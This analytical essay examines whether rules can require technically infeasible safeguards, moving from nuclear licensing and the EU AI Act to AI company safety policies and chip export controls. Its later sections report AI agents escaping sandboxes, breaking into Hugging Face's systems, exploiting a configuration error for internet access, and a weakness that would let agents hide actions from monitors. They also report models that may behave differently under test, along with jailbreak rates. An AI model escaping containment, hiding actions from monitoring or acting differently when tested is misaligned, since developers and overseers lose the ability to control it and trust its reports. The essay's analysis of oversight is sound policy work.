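Who bears the cost also matters, as does how easily they can organise. The carmakers in California knew what each missing car would cost them, and the refiners could count their credits. When the state refused new reactors, the cost fell partly on utilities, which could build other plants and recover the money from customers, and partly on future electricity users, who could not know what their bills would otherwise have been.

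A substitute for an activity makes it easier for officials to withhold permission, as gas-fired power stations did for nuclear ones. But when the substitute is for the required safeguard, it makes the requirement easier to waive, as cleaner petrol cars did in 1996, because officials can still reduce the harm.

A built-in waiver largely decides in advance whether a rule will be relaxed if the technology does not arrive. Congress wrote one into the biofuel law, so the EPA had to reduce the requirement and could argue only about the forecast. Without a waiver, politicians can still change the rule, as Wisconsin's repeal shows, but they have to do it openly. A waiver is also partly a result of the other three conditions, because legislators are likely to include one when they already suspect that they could not bear to enforce the rule.

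Four cases are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most, especially as they tend to occur together. Both prohibitions concern nuclear power, which many voters feared and wanted to stop anyway. For those voters, a condition that nobody could meet was an advantage, and Germany and California probably held firm partly out of opposition to nuclear energy more than patience about a missing technique.

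### What remains of "only"

The feasibility thesis, that rules can require only what is technically achievable, is wrong as a statement about law when a rule sets conditions for a permission. The German court said that the necessary precaution may exceed what anyone can do, and California's condition has stood for decades without being met. The thesis is also wrong for duties to supply something, since Congress could validly pass a statute requiring 500 million gallons of a fuel that barely existed.

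The claim that rules can require only what is technically achievable still has some force as a prediction of what officials will enforce. California's board and Congress both adopted demands that industry could not meet, but officials gave way as the deadline came near. The limit applied mainly where a company had to deliver a product. Where a rule forbade something new until a condition was met, governments could wait indefinitely, because waiting did not put anyone in breach of the law.

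## The EU AI Act and the standards that were not ready, 2021 to 2026

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had finished the technical standards meant to explain how to comply with it. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the duties that relied on them. The postponement would support the political version of the feasibility thesis, that officials will not hold an industry to something it cannot do, only if the standards were late because nobody knew how to comply. A committee can also miss a deadline because it has not finished the paperwork.

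The Act sorts AI by risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

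Like other EU product laws, the Act states its duties in broad terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, but the Act gives no figure for either. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, supply the details in documents called harmonised standards. The national bodies nominate experts to draft each standard in committee, then vote on the draft. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat the company as having met the corresponding duty. A company can use another method but typically has to show that it protects people at least as well.

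The Act's duties are mostly harm-based, because they start from the need to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards are closer to technology-based, because committees mainly write down what good practitioners already do. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), international standards record best practices developed over decades. Large neural networks, the programs behind most recent advances in AI, learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and nobody had decades of practice with them.

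### Whether anyone could write the standards

Before the committees had begun drafting, Pouget (2023), in *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, warned that effective standards might be technically impossible. Neural networks can learn the wrong thing from their data. For example, a network trained to recognise objects may learn to recognise their backgrounds instead, and testers will discover this only if someone thinks to test for it. Users got ChatGPT to produce dangerous content within hours, although its developer had worked to prevent this. Human oversight did not solve the problem either, because the tools for explaining a network's decisions were unreliable, and two popular ones could make an untrustworthy model look sound. Pouget stressed that the necessary tests did not exist, so engineers were not skipping them to save money.

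He expected one of three outcomes. The committees might write weak standards around imperfect tests. He thought this was the most likely result if the EU left the work to organisations with large industry interests. They might instead produce vague standards or none, and national authorities would then judge each product separately, slowly and inconsistently. Or the EU might accept that the most complex systems could not meet the law's requirements, and keep them off the market until someone understood them better.

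The last option would turn the Act into a conditional prohibition, much like German reactor licensing. Pouget's argument therefore supports the feasibility thesis less than it first appears to. He accepted that nobody might be able to meet the requirements, but concluded that companies should then change their systems, not that the EU should lower its expectations.

His argument is most convincing for systems that handle open-ended requests. He conceded that existing tools might be good enough for narrow, low-risk uses, and some of the uses the Act classes as high-risk are also narrow. For decades, banks have checked statistical credit scores against borrowers' repayments, so a standard for testing such scores doesn't need a breakthrough.

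### What policies demanded and what researchers could do

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research.

| Area | What policies demanded | What research offered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training data with suitable statistical properties and little bias | No agreed definition of fairness |
| Computing power | Notice of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (the EU's threshold) | No way for outsiders to verify that someone is training a large model |
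| Models | Evaluations that reflect the state of the art | No tests at all for many risks |
| Output | Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content | Good progress on watermarks, little on detecting unmarked content |

These gaps differ in kind. A developer can easily comply with the EU's notification rule because it can count the calculations in its own training run. The problem is verification feasibility, since authorities would struggle to find a developer that failed to notify them.

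Fairness lacks an agreed definition partly because defining it requires a choice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women hold the required licence. A tool that made no mistakes would select exactly those 70 people. It would also select women at 40 percent of the rate for men, and American guidance treats anything below 80 percent as a warning sign of discrimination. No research can make the tool select exactly the qualified applicants and also select men and women at similar rates, so someone has to choose between these two ideas of fairness.

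Some of the gaps had narrowed by 2026. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), a staff summary of talks at a Washington conference, reports that security chips in Chromebooks and data centres can already control and attest to what software a machine runs. The chips could help an honest developer prove what it did, but they would not reveal a training run on undeclared machines.

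At the same conference, Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI described tests of whether models would try to persuade people to join terrorist groups or commit similar crimes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90 percent of the time, while its successor and models from three other companies almost never did. A safeguard against that behaviour therefore exists, and the difficulty is getting every company to apply it to every model. However, a model that refuses a plain request may comply when a user disguises it.

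New gaps had also appeared. Ben Bucknall of Oxford pointed out that companies may switch model versions without notice, so customers cannot tell which version they are using, and an evaluation may cover a different one. Patricia Paskov of the RAND Corporation argued that the AI Act and similar frameworks assess models one at a time, although AI agents (systems that take actions) increasingly interact. In her preliminary tests, agents approved 5 percent of requests that broke a policy. This rose to 11 percent with simple prompting for coercion and 14 percent with prompting for persuasion.

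### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

A rule also needs an agency that can administer it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined the technical and institutional feasibility of four proposals for American law, all of which have counterparts in the EU Act.

Developers may be unable to comply even with disclosure rules, which seem the easiest to impose because a regulator only has to request information. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's effects or explain its individual outputs, so they may not have the information requested. Deciding what counts as AI is also difficult. When US federal agencies had to list their own uses of AI, the border agency left out its facial scanning because it did not classify that as AI.

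A register needs a criterion for who must sign up. Guha and colleagues doubt that computing power is a good one, because better methods keep giving smaller models the abilities of larger ones, and developers can add abilities after registering. Enforcement may also be weak. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55 percent had broken the federal rules on reporting results, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

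Licensing requires a test before a product goes on sale. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, whereas nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. Each update also raises the question of whether the licence still applies. But licensing is evidently feasible when the use is narrow. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI medical devices by October 2022, and had begun to explore approving some later changes in advance.

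Auditors need agreed criteria. New York City twice postponed a law on auditing hiring software while officials clarified what auditors had to measure. Auditors also have to be independent of the companies that pay them.

Guha and colleagues define technical feasibility as the availability of consensus solutions. This demanding definition suits a regulator who expects to defend a rule in court, but it makes any serious disagreement a technical obstacle, even when the people disagreeing have a financial interest. Scrubbers would have failed this test in 1971, because power companies disputed that they worked. Guha and colleagues recommend that the government start by collecting reports of AI incidents, which requires little technical capacity. They deliberately leave aside whether Congress would pass any of their proposals.

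### A score of 90 percent

The weakness of evaluations matters most for the AI Act, because the Act relies on tests for both high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those general-purpose models must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

At the 2026 conference, Anka Reuel discussed an AI agent that pre-screens people for benefits and has a reported accuracy of 90 percent. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, she showed that its actual performance could be between 72 and 100 percent.

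One common source of such uncertainty is a small number of test cases. If a system gets a share p of n cases right, the usual 95 percent range for its true accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 9 right answers out of 10, the formula gives 90 percent plus or minus 19 points, or from 71 percent to the maximum of 100, though it is crude for so few cases. With 900 out of 1,000, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. If a standard required 85 percent accuracy, a supplier that scored 90 percent would need about 140 test cases for the whole range to lie above that threshold. A committee could write this test into a standard without waiting for any research.

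Running more test cases does not show whether accuracy is the right measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 100 of them are eligible. An agent that turns everyone down is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 90 percent. An agent that approves all 100 eligible people and another 100 by mistake is also right 900 times. The first agent denies the benefit to everyone eligible, while the second wastes some money. A standard could deal with this too, by setting a separate limit for each type of error.

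It is harder to show that a test predicts what happens in real use. OpenAI cited its HealthBench test to support its claim that GPT-5 can help people make healthcare decisions. Reuel objected that the company had not matched the test's questions to clinically recognised conditions or shown that higher scores predict better outcomes for patients. Showing that link would take studies of patients. Testers may not know which cases to include when they test a general-purpose model for rare and dangerous behaviour, which was Pouget's original worry.

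### Marking content "as far as technically feasible"

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. This qualification applies to how well the marking works, so a provider may comply with a fragile watermark but cannot omit marking on the grounds that all watermarks are fragile.

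The simplest mark is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to a file. It is lost if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it during upload. A watermark is part of the content. In an image, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that software designed for it can detect. Heavy compression or cropping can weaken the pattern, and redrawing the image with another AI model can often remove it.

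Researchers at the University of Maryland published an influential method for watermarking text in 2023. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, choosing each from several likely candidates. Before each choice, the program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green words to detect the watermark.

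In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 will be green by chance. Suppose the watermark raises this to 140. Ordinary writing would contain that many green words only about once in 100 million times, so a text that does is almost certainly watermarked. But a 20-word message with the same share has only 14 green words, and about one in 17 ordinary messages of that length has at least that many. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 words at random, only about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs survive, and the expected green count falls to about 110. Ordinary writing reaches that about one time in 11.

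Google added a text watermark to its Gemini chatbot and reported in 2024 that a test on about 20 million responses found no loss of quality. A willing company can therefore mark text, although a determined user can remove the mark. Providers who release a model for anyone to download have a bigger problem, because users can delete the code that adds the watermark. Stephen Casper of MIT described a similar difficulty with content filters at the 2026 conference. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 with safeguards in April 2022. Four months later, Stable Diffusion was released openly without content filtering, and within two days it was the main tool for making sexual images of people without their consent.

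A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text, and software that tries to recognise unmarked AI text is unreliable. Guha and colleagues cite research that found these detectors biased against non-native English speakers.

Independent experts have drafted a voluntary code for the Commission on marking AI-generated content. In their first draft, from December 2025, they treat no single technique as sufficient. They ask providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, and to give the public a free way to check whether content came from their systems. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

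New systems have had to comply with the marking rule since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. The Commission had proposed February 2027 for these systems, but legislators chose the earlier date. They could do so partly because the feasibility clause limits the duty to what is technically possible. The drawback is that the clause may let a company comply by using marks that don't last.

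### Two missed deadlines and an amendment

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. Ze Shen Chin, a standards researcher who spoke at the 2026 conference, said the committee missed its April 2025 deadline and then a revised deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures to speed up the work, using small drafting groups and allowing some standards to skip a final vote.

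In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until some months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 or August 2028 as the latest start dates. California's 1960 law had similarly made exhaust limits wait for approved devices. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the Commission's condition and turned the two latest dates into fixed start dates, so further delays to the standards will not automatically delay the duties. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported their provisional agreement. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

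| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

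The Act will therefore take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), seven years after the Commission proposed it. EU legislators kept the high-risk duties, whereas Congress weakened its nitrogen oxide limit for cars. But according to Mondaq, the delay also exempts high-risk systems already in service on the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt as long as its maker does not significantly change the design.

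On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, which is how a company organises and documents its work. It does not specify how accurate or robust a system has to be. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing from early December, explains that companies following the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. In late November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

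### The Code that was ready

The rules for general-purpose models began on schedule because the Commission used another process. In September 2024 it convened independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. Chin noted that authorities confirmed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. (The Act had actually called for codes to be ready by 2 May.)

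The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations and risk management, which its glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. It also allows companies to use other methods that work as well or better. The requirement can therefore become stricter as research improves, without anyone amending the text.

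This wording is close to the top level of German technology law, but the consequences differ. A German authority had to refuse a reactor licence if a necessary precaution did not exist. Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable by criteria it sets itself. A missing technique can therefore stop a release only if the developer's own criteria require that technique.

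The drafters also saved time by leaving much of the Code open to interpretation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, analyses how to interpret the commitment to assign responsibility for risk within a company. The commitment names four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None of them depends on solving an open technical problem, yet more than a year after the Code appeared, the report found that the commitment needed clarification.

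### How much of the delay was technical

Chin attributed the difference between the standards and the Code to trade-offs between consensus, enforcement strength, specificity and speed. Formal standardisation tends to be slow because national bodies have to agree on detailed text with legal force. He added that everyone wants standards, but incentives often favour the laxest version or the slowest process. A company has little reason to help finish a standard if it expects legislators to postpone the duty until the standard is ready.

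Most of the delay up to 2026 seems to have been procedural. The standard for quality management systems required no new research, because companies have used such systems for decades, but its reference appeared in the Official Journal almost 18 months after the original deadline. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but the Commission published only a draft, in May. Both documents could have been late even if researchers had solved every problem on Reuel and colleagues' list.

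The technical gaps probably matter more for the standards on accuracy and robustness, none of which had reached the Official Journal when the quality management standard did. Experts who dispute what a test measures will take longer to agree on it, so immature science also slows the procedure. A faster committee could have produced useful requirements for sample sizes, error rates and record-keeping well before 2026, but not a test that guarantees a general-purpose model will behave safely in every use.

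The late standards did not oblige legislators to postpone anything. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Companies could also have justified their methods case by case, at greater expense and with less certainty. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says the missing guidance and standards made the August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses. That complaint is fair, especially for small businesses, but it is mainly about cost and uncertainty, and much of the uncertainty came from unfinished official work.

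The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards against it. Providers had just over four months to comply, and legislators did not wait for a harmonised standard to define "reasonable".

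## Company commitments, chip tracking and American law, 2023 to 2026

While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, some of the companies it would regulate began making if-then commitments. In such a commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability its models do not yet have and the safeguards it would need if they gained it. If a model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops until they are. The commitment is a conditional prohibition that the company imposes on itself, so it can require safeguards that nobody has built.

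METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, formulated the idea in early 2023. Its policy director, Painter, gives a common example in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would need strong evidence that the model refuses such requests. The developer would also have to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, since they could train the refusals away. For a model that could automate AI research, the developer might need security that keeps out foreign governments, or a convincing argument that it can control the model. Painter said this "might not be technically possible even today".

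People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment, because someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away expects it to impose no burden. Painter has also seen companies hire more security and safety staff once their leaders realised that a missing safeguard could delay the next model. The burden is heaviest for small companies. A start-up with 30 employees can be at the forefront of AI research, and it might have to move all of them to security work. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish policies of this kind under an agreement from a 2024 summit in Seoul.

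### The safeguards that Anthropic built

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

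Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It specified the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0. ASL-3 mainly covers models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, Anthropic had to make such models hard to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse.

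Nobody had a reliable defence against jailbreaks in 2023. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that scan what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. In a test the company reported in early 2025, jailbreaks worked 86 percent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 percent of the time with them. The classifiers made the model about 24 percent more expensive to run. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and has since described the cost as reasonable.

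The promise therefore came more than a year before the technique. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. He works for the company and led the drafting of version 3.0, so he is well informed but not impartial. Much of the work he describes was organisational. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into systems already serving customers, someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the cloud companies that also sell Claude had to run the same safeguards. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

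The security half of ASL-3 is harder to judge, because people at Anthropic disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic could probably have met without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its network. (At 1 megabyte per second, copying a model of 1,000 gigabytes would take more than eleven days.) Days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the standard did not cover theft by some sophisticated insiders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with implementing ASL-3 but adds that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

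### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and gave up the general promise to pause.

| Earlier promise | Could Anthropic keep it? | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Make models hard to jailbreak for help with weapons | Yes, from May 2025 | Anthropic keeps the safeguard |
| Protect weights to the ASL-3 standard | Yes, on the less demanding reading | Anthropic keeps the safeguard |
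| Protect weights from state-backed thieves | Not soon, unless it paused or nearly did | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Yes, at any time | Anthropic would delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic gave both technical and competitive reasons. Its main technical evidence was a RAND report that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. RAND describes SL5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, as "currently not possible". But the strictest security Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, one level lower. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that ASL-4 security in the old policy also meant SL4. RAND's remark about SL5 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's next step was impossible.

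Karnofsky makes a better technical argument. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to make the weights safe from state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's work so severely that it amounted to a pause. His argument concerns how quickly the safeguard could be built. Anthropic might have been able to build it if it had stopped advancing its models in the meantime, as it had promised.

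Anthropic gave competition as its reason for not stopping. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

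The promises that Anthropic retained support the same conclusion. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't. The same technology would be missing in these situations as in any other, and only the competitors' position would differ. It seems, then, that technical difficulty made the old promise burdensome and competition made Anthropic unwilling to accept that burden.

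### Knowing when the condition has been met

An if-then commitment also works only if someone can tell whether the "if" has happened. Anthropic found this much harder than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

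Companies also have a reason to interpret such evidence in their own favour. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. California's carmakers had a similar problem in the early 1960s, when proving that a device worked would have forced them to install it.

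Anthropic has kept adjusting the thresholds. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the threshold for automating AI research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 81 times. The company would still have to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from extra staff or chips, and honest analysts could disagree about the split.

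Critics discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses.

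Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund note that in the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency", while the second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

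### OpenAI stops and restarts

Karnofsky also wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for about two weeks, and its largest planned run for slightly longer.

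In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October. It had tightened security and cut its training systems off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To test these measures, it had teams of AI agents try to break out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it fixed these before restarting, and that it had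 found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

The autumn pause shows that a developer can stop for 11 days when safeguards are missing, but it is weak evidence about the pause of several years that Karnofsky had in mind. The safeguards also needed less invention than those at the higher levels of Anthropic's old policy. Disconnecting a computer from the internet is an old precaution, and its main drawback is that it slows some research. One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

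OpenAI set the condition for restarting and decided for itself that it had met it. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had examined some of OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

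### Arguing that a system is safe enough

In September OpenAI also called for developers to make a safety case before they continue frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The regulator requires each operator to show that its own combination of safeguards is adequate, instead of prescribing each one.

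Until recently, AI developers could argue that a model was safe because it was not capable enough to do much harm. Painter warned in early 2025 that this argument was becoming harder to make. On METR's research tasks, which took human experts eight hours, AI models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Once a model passes such tests, the developer has to argue either that it can contain the model or that the model will not try to cause harm.

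A containment argument can use numbers. Suppose a developer gives its agents a million tasks. On one task in 100 the agent tries to leave its sandbox, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 10. If the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, there will be about ten undetected escapes. If every agent that gets out can also switch off the monitor, there will be about 100. Weaknesses like the one METR and Redwood found therefore matter a great deal to a safety case. The rate of escape attempts is also very hard to estimate, because a capable model may behave well when it detects a test.

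A rule that requires a safety case is a conditional prohibition, and how strict it is depends on who judges the argument. A developer judging its own case can accept a weak argument, while an independent regulator may find that nobody can yet make a good one for the most capable models, and training would stop. German authorities were in that position with reactor licences. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, but it has trained new models without waiting for that arrangement.

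### Where a chip can be

Unlike the companies' promises, which concern what happens inside a developer, American export controls concern where equipment goes. In 2025 Gleave cited an estimate that smugglers had taken more than 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, worth about $2.5 billion, into China in twelve months. A buyer in a third country can order chips legally and pass them on through a shell company, so officials need a way to locate chips after the sale.

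One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures the time. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so

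d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where d is the distance between the server and the chip, t is the time for the round trip, and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose a company says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. The server sends the chip a message and receives a reply 10 milliseconds later. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. It can't be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A chip that is in Kuala Lumpur can pass this test fairly easily. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round trip takes about 3 milliseconds, which leaves 7 for indirect cables and processing. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least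 30 milliseconds however good its connection was.

The test can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, but it cannot prove that the chip is far away. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Beijing or from a busy network in Kuala Lumpur, since the formula gives only a maximum distance, in this case 6,000 kilometres. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometres to that maximum, so officials need servers fairly close to where companies say their chips are.

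There are other ways to get around a location check. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it on a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would respond in the chip's place. It is easier to disconnect the chip, so officials also need a rule for chips that don't respond. A customer in China can also rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

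### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export, using methods feasible at the time of enactment. Its sponsors thus wrote the feasibility thesis into the bill as a technology-based standard.

Nvidia made its own software public that December, about seven months after the bill. The software lets customers monitor their chips and can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. It is useful to data-centre owners who want to keep track of their equipment, but it does little to catch smugglers because installing it is optional.

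It is less clear that the bill led to Nvidia's software. Nvidia presented the software as a service to customers, and its chips already had the cryptographic features the software uses. The company also had reason to avoid anything that looked compulsory, because Chinese regulators had summoned it in July 2025 over suspicions that its chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any such function. Still, the software makes it hard to argue that location checks are technically infeasible.

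By late March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill almost unanimously, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* reports that Representative Bill Foster described the committee vote at the 2026 Washington conference and said cryptographic location checks made the bill workable. At the same conference Dominic Rizzo, whose company makes security chips, proposed protecting chip makers from some legal liability if they followed standard security practices, a gentler approach than a purely punitive mandate.

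### Audits without settled methods

State legislators have mostly required companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. Most leading companies already had such frameworks. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

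This fits the experience of Karnofsky, who has tried to get such rules adopted. He found it much easier to get support for requiring something developers already did than something nobody did, because officials cared a great deal about what was feasible without slowing the industry. His account is a fairly direct statement of the political version of the feasibility thesis, though he thinks the pattern reflects the current political climate and may change.

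Illinois's SB 315 goes further and sets 2028 as the start date for audits. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of a developer's risk assessments. Auditors, as well as developers, therefore have until 2028 to learn how to carry out these audits.

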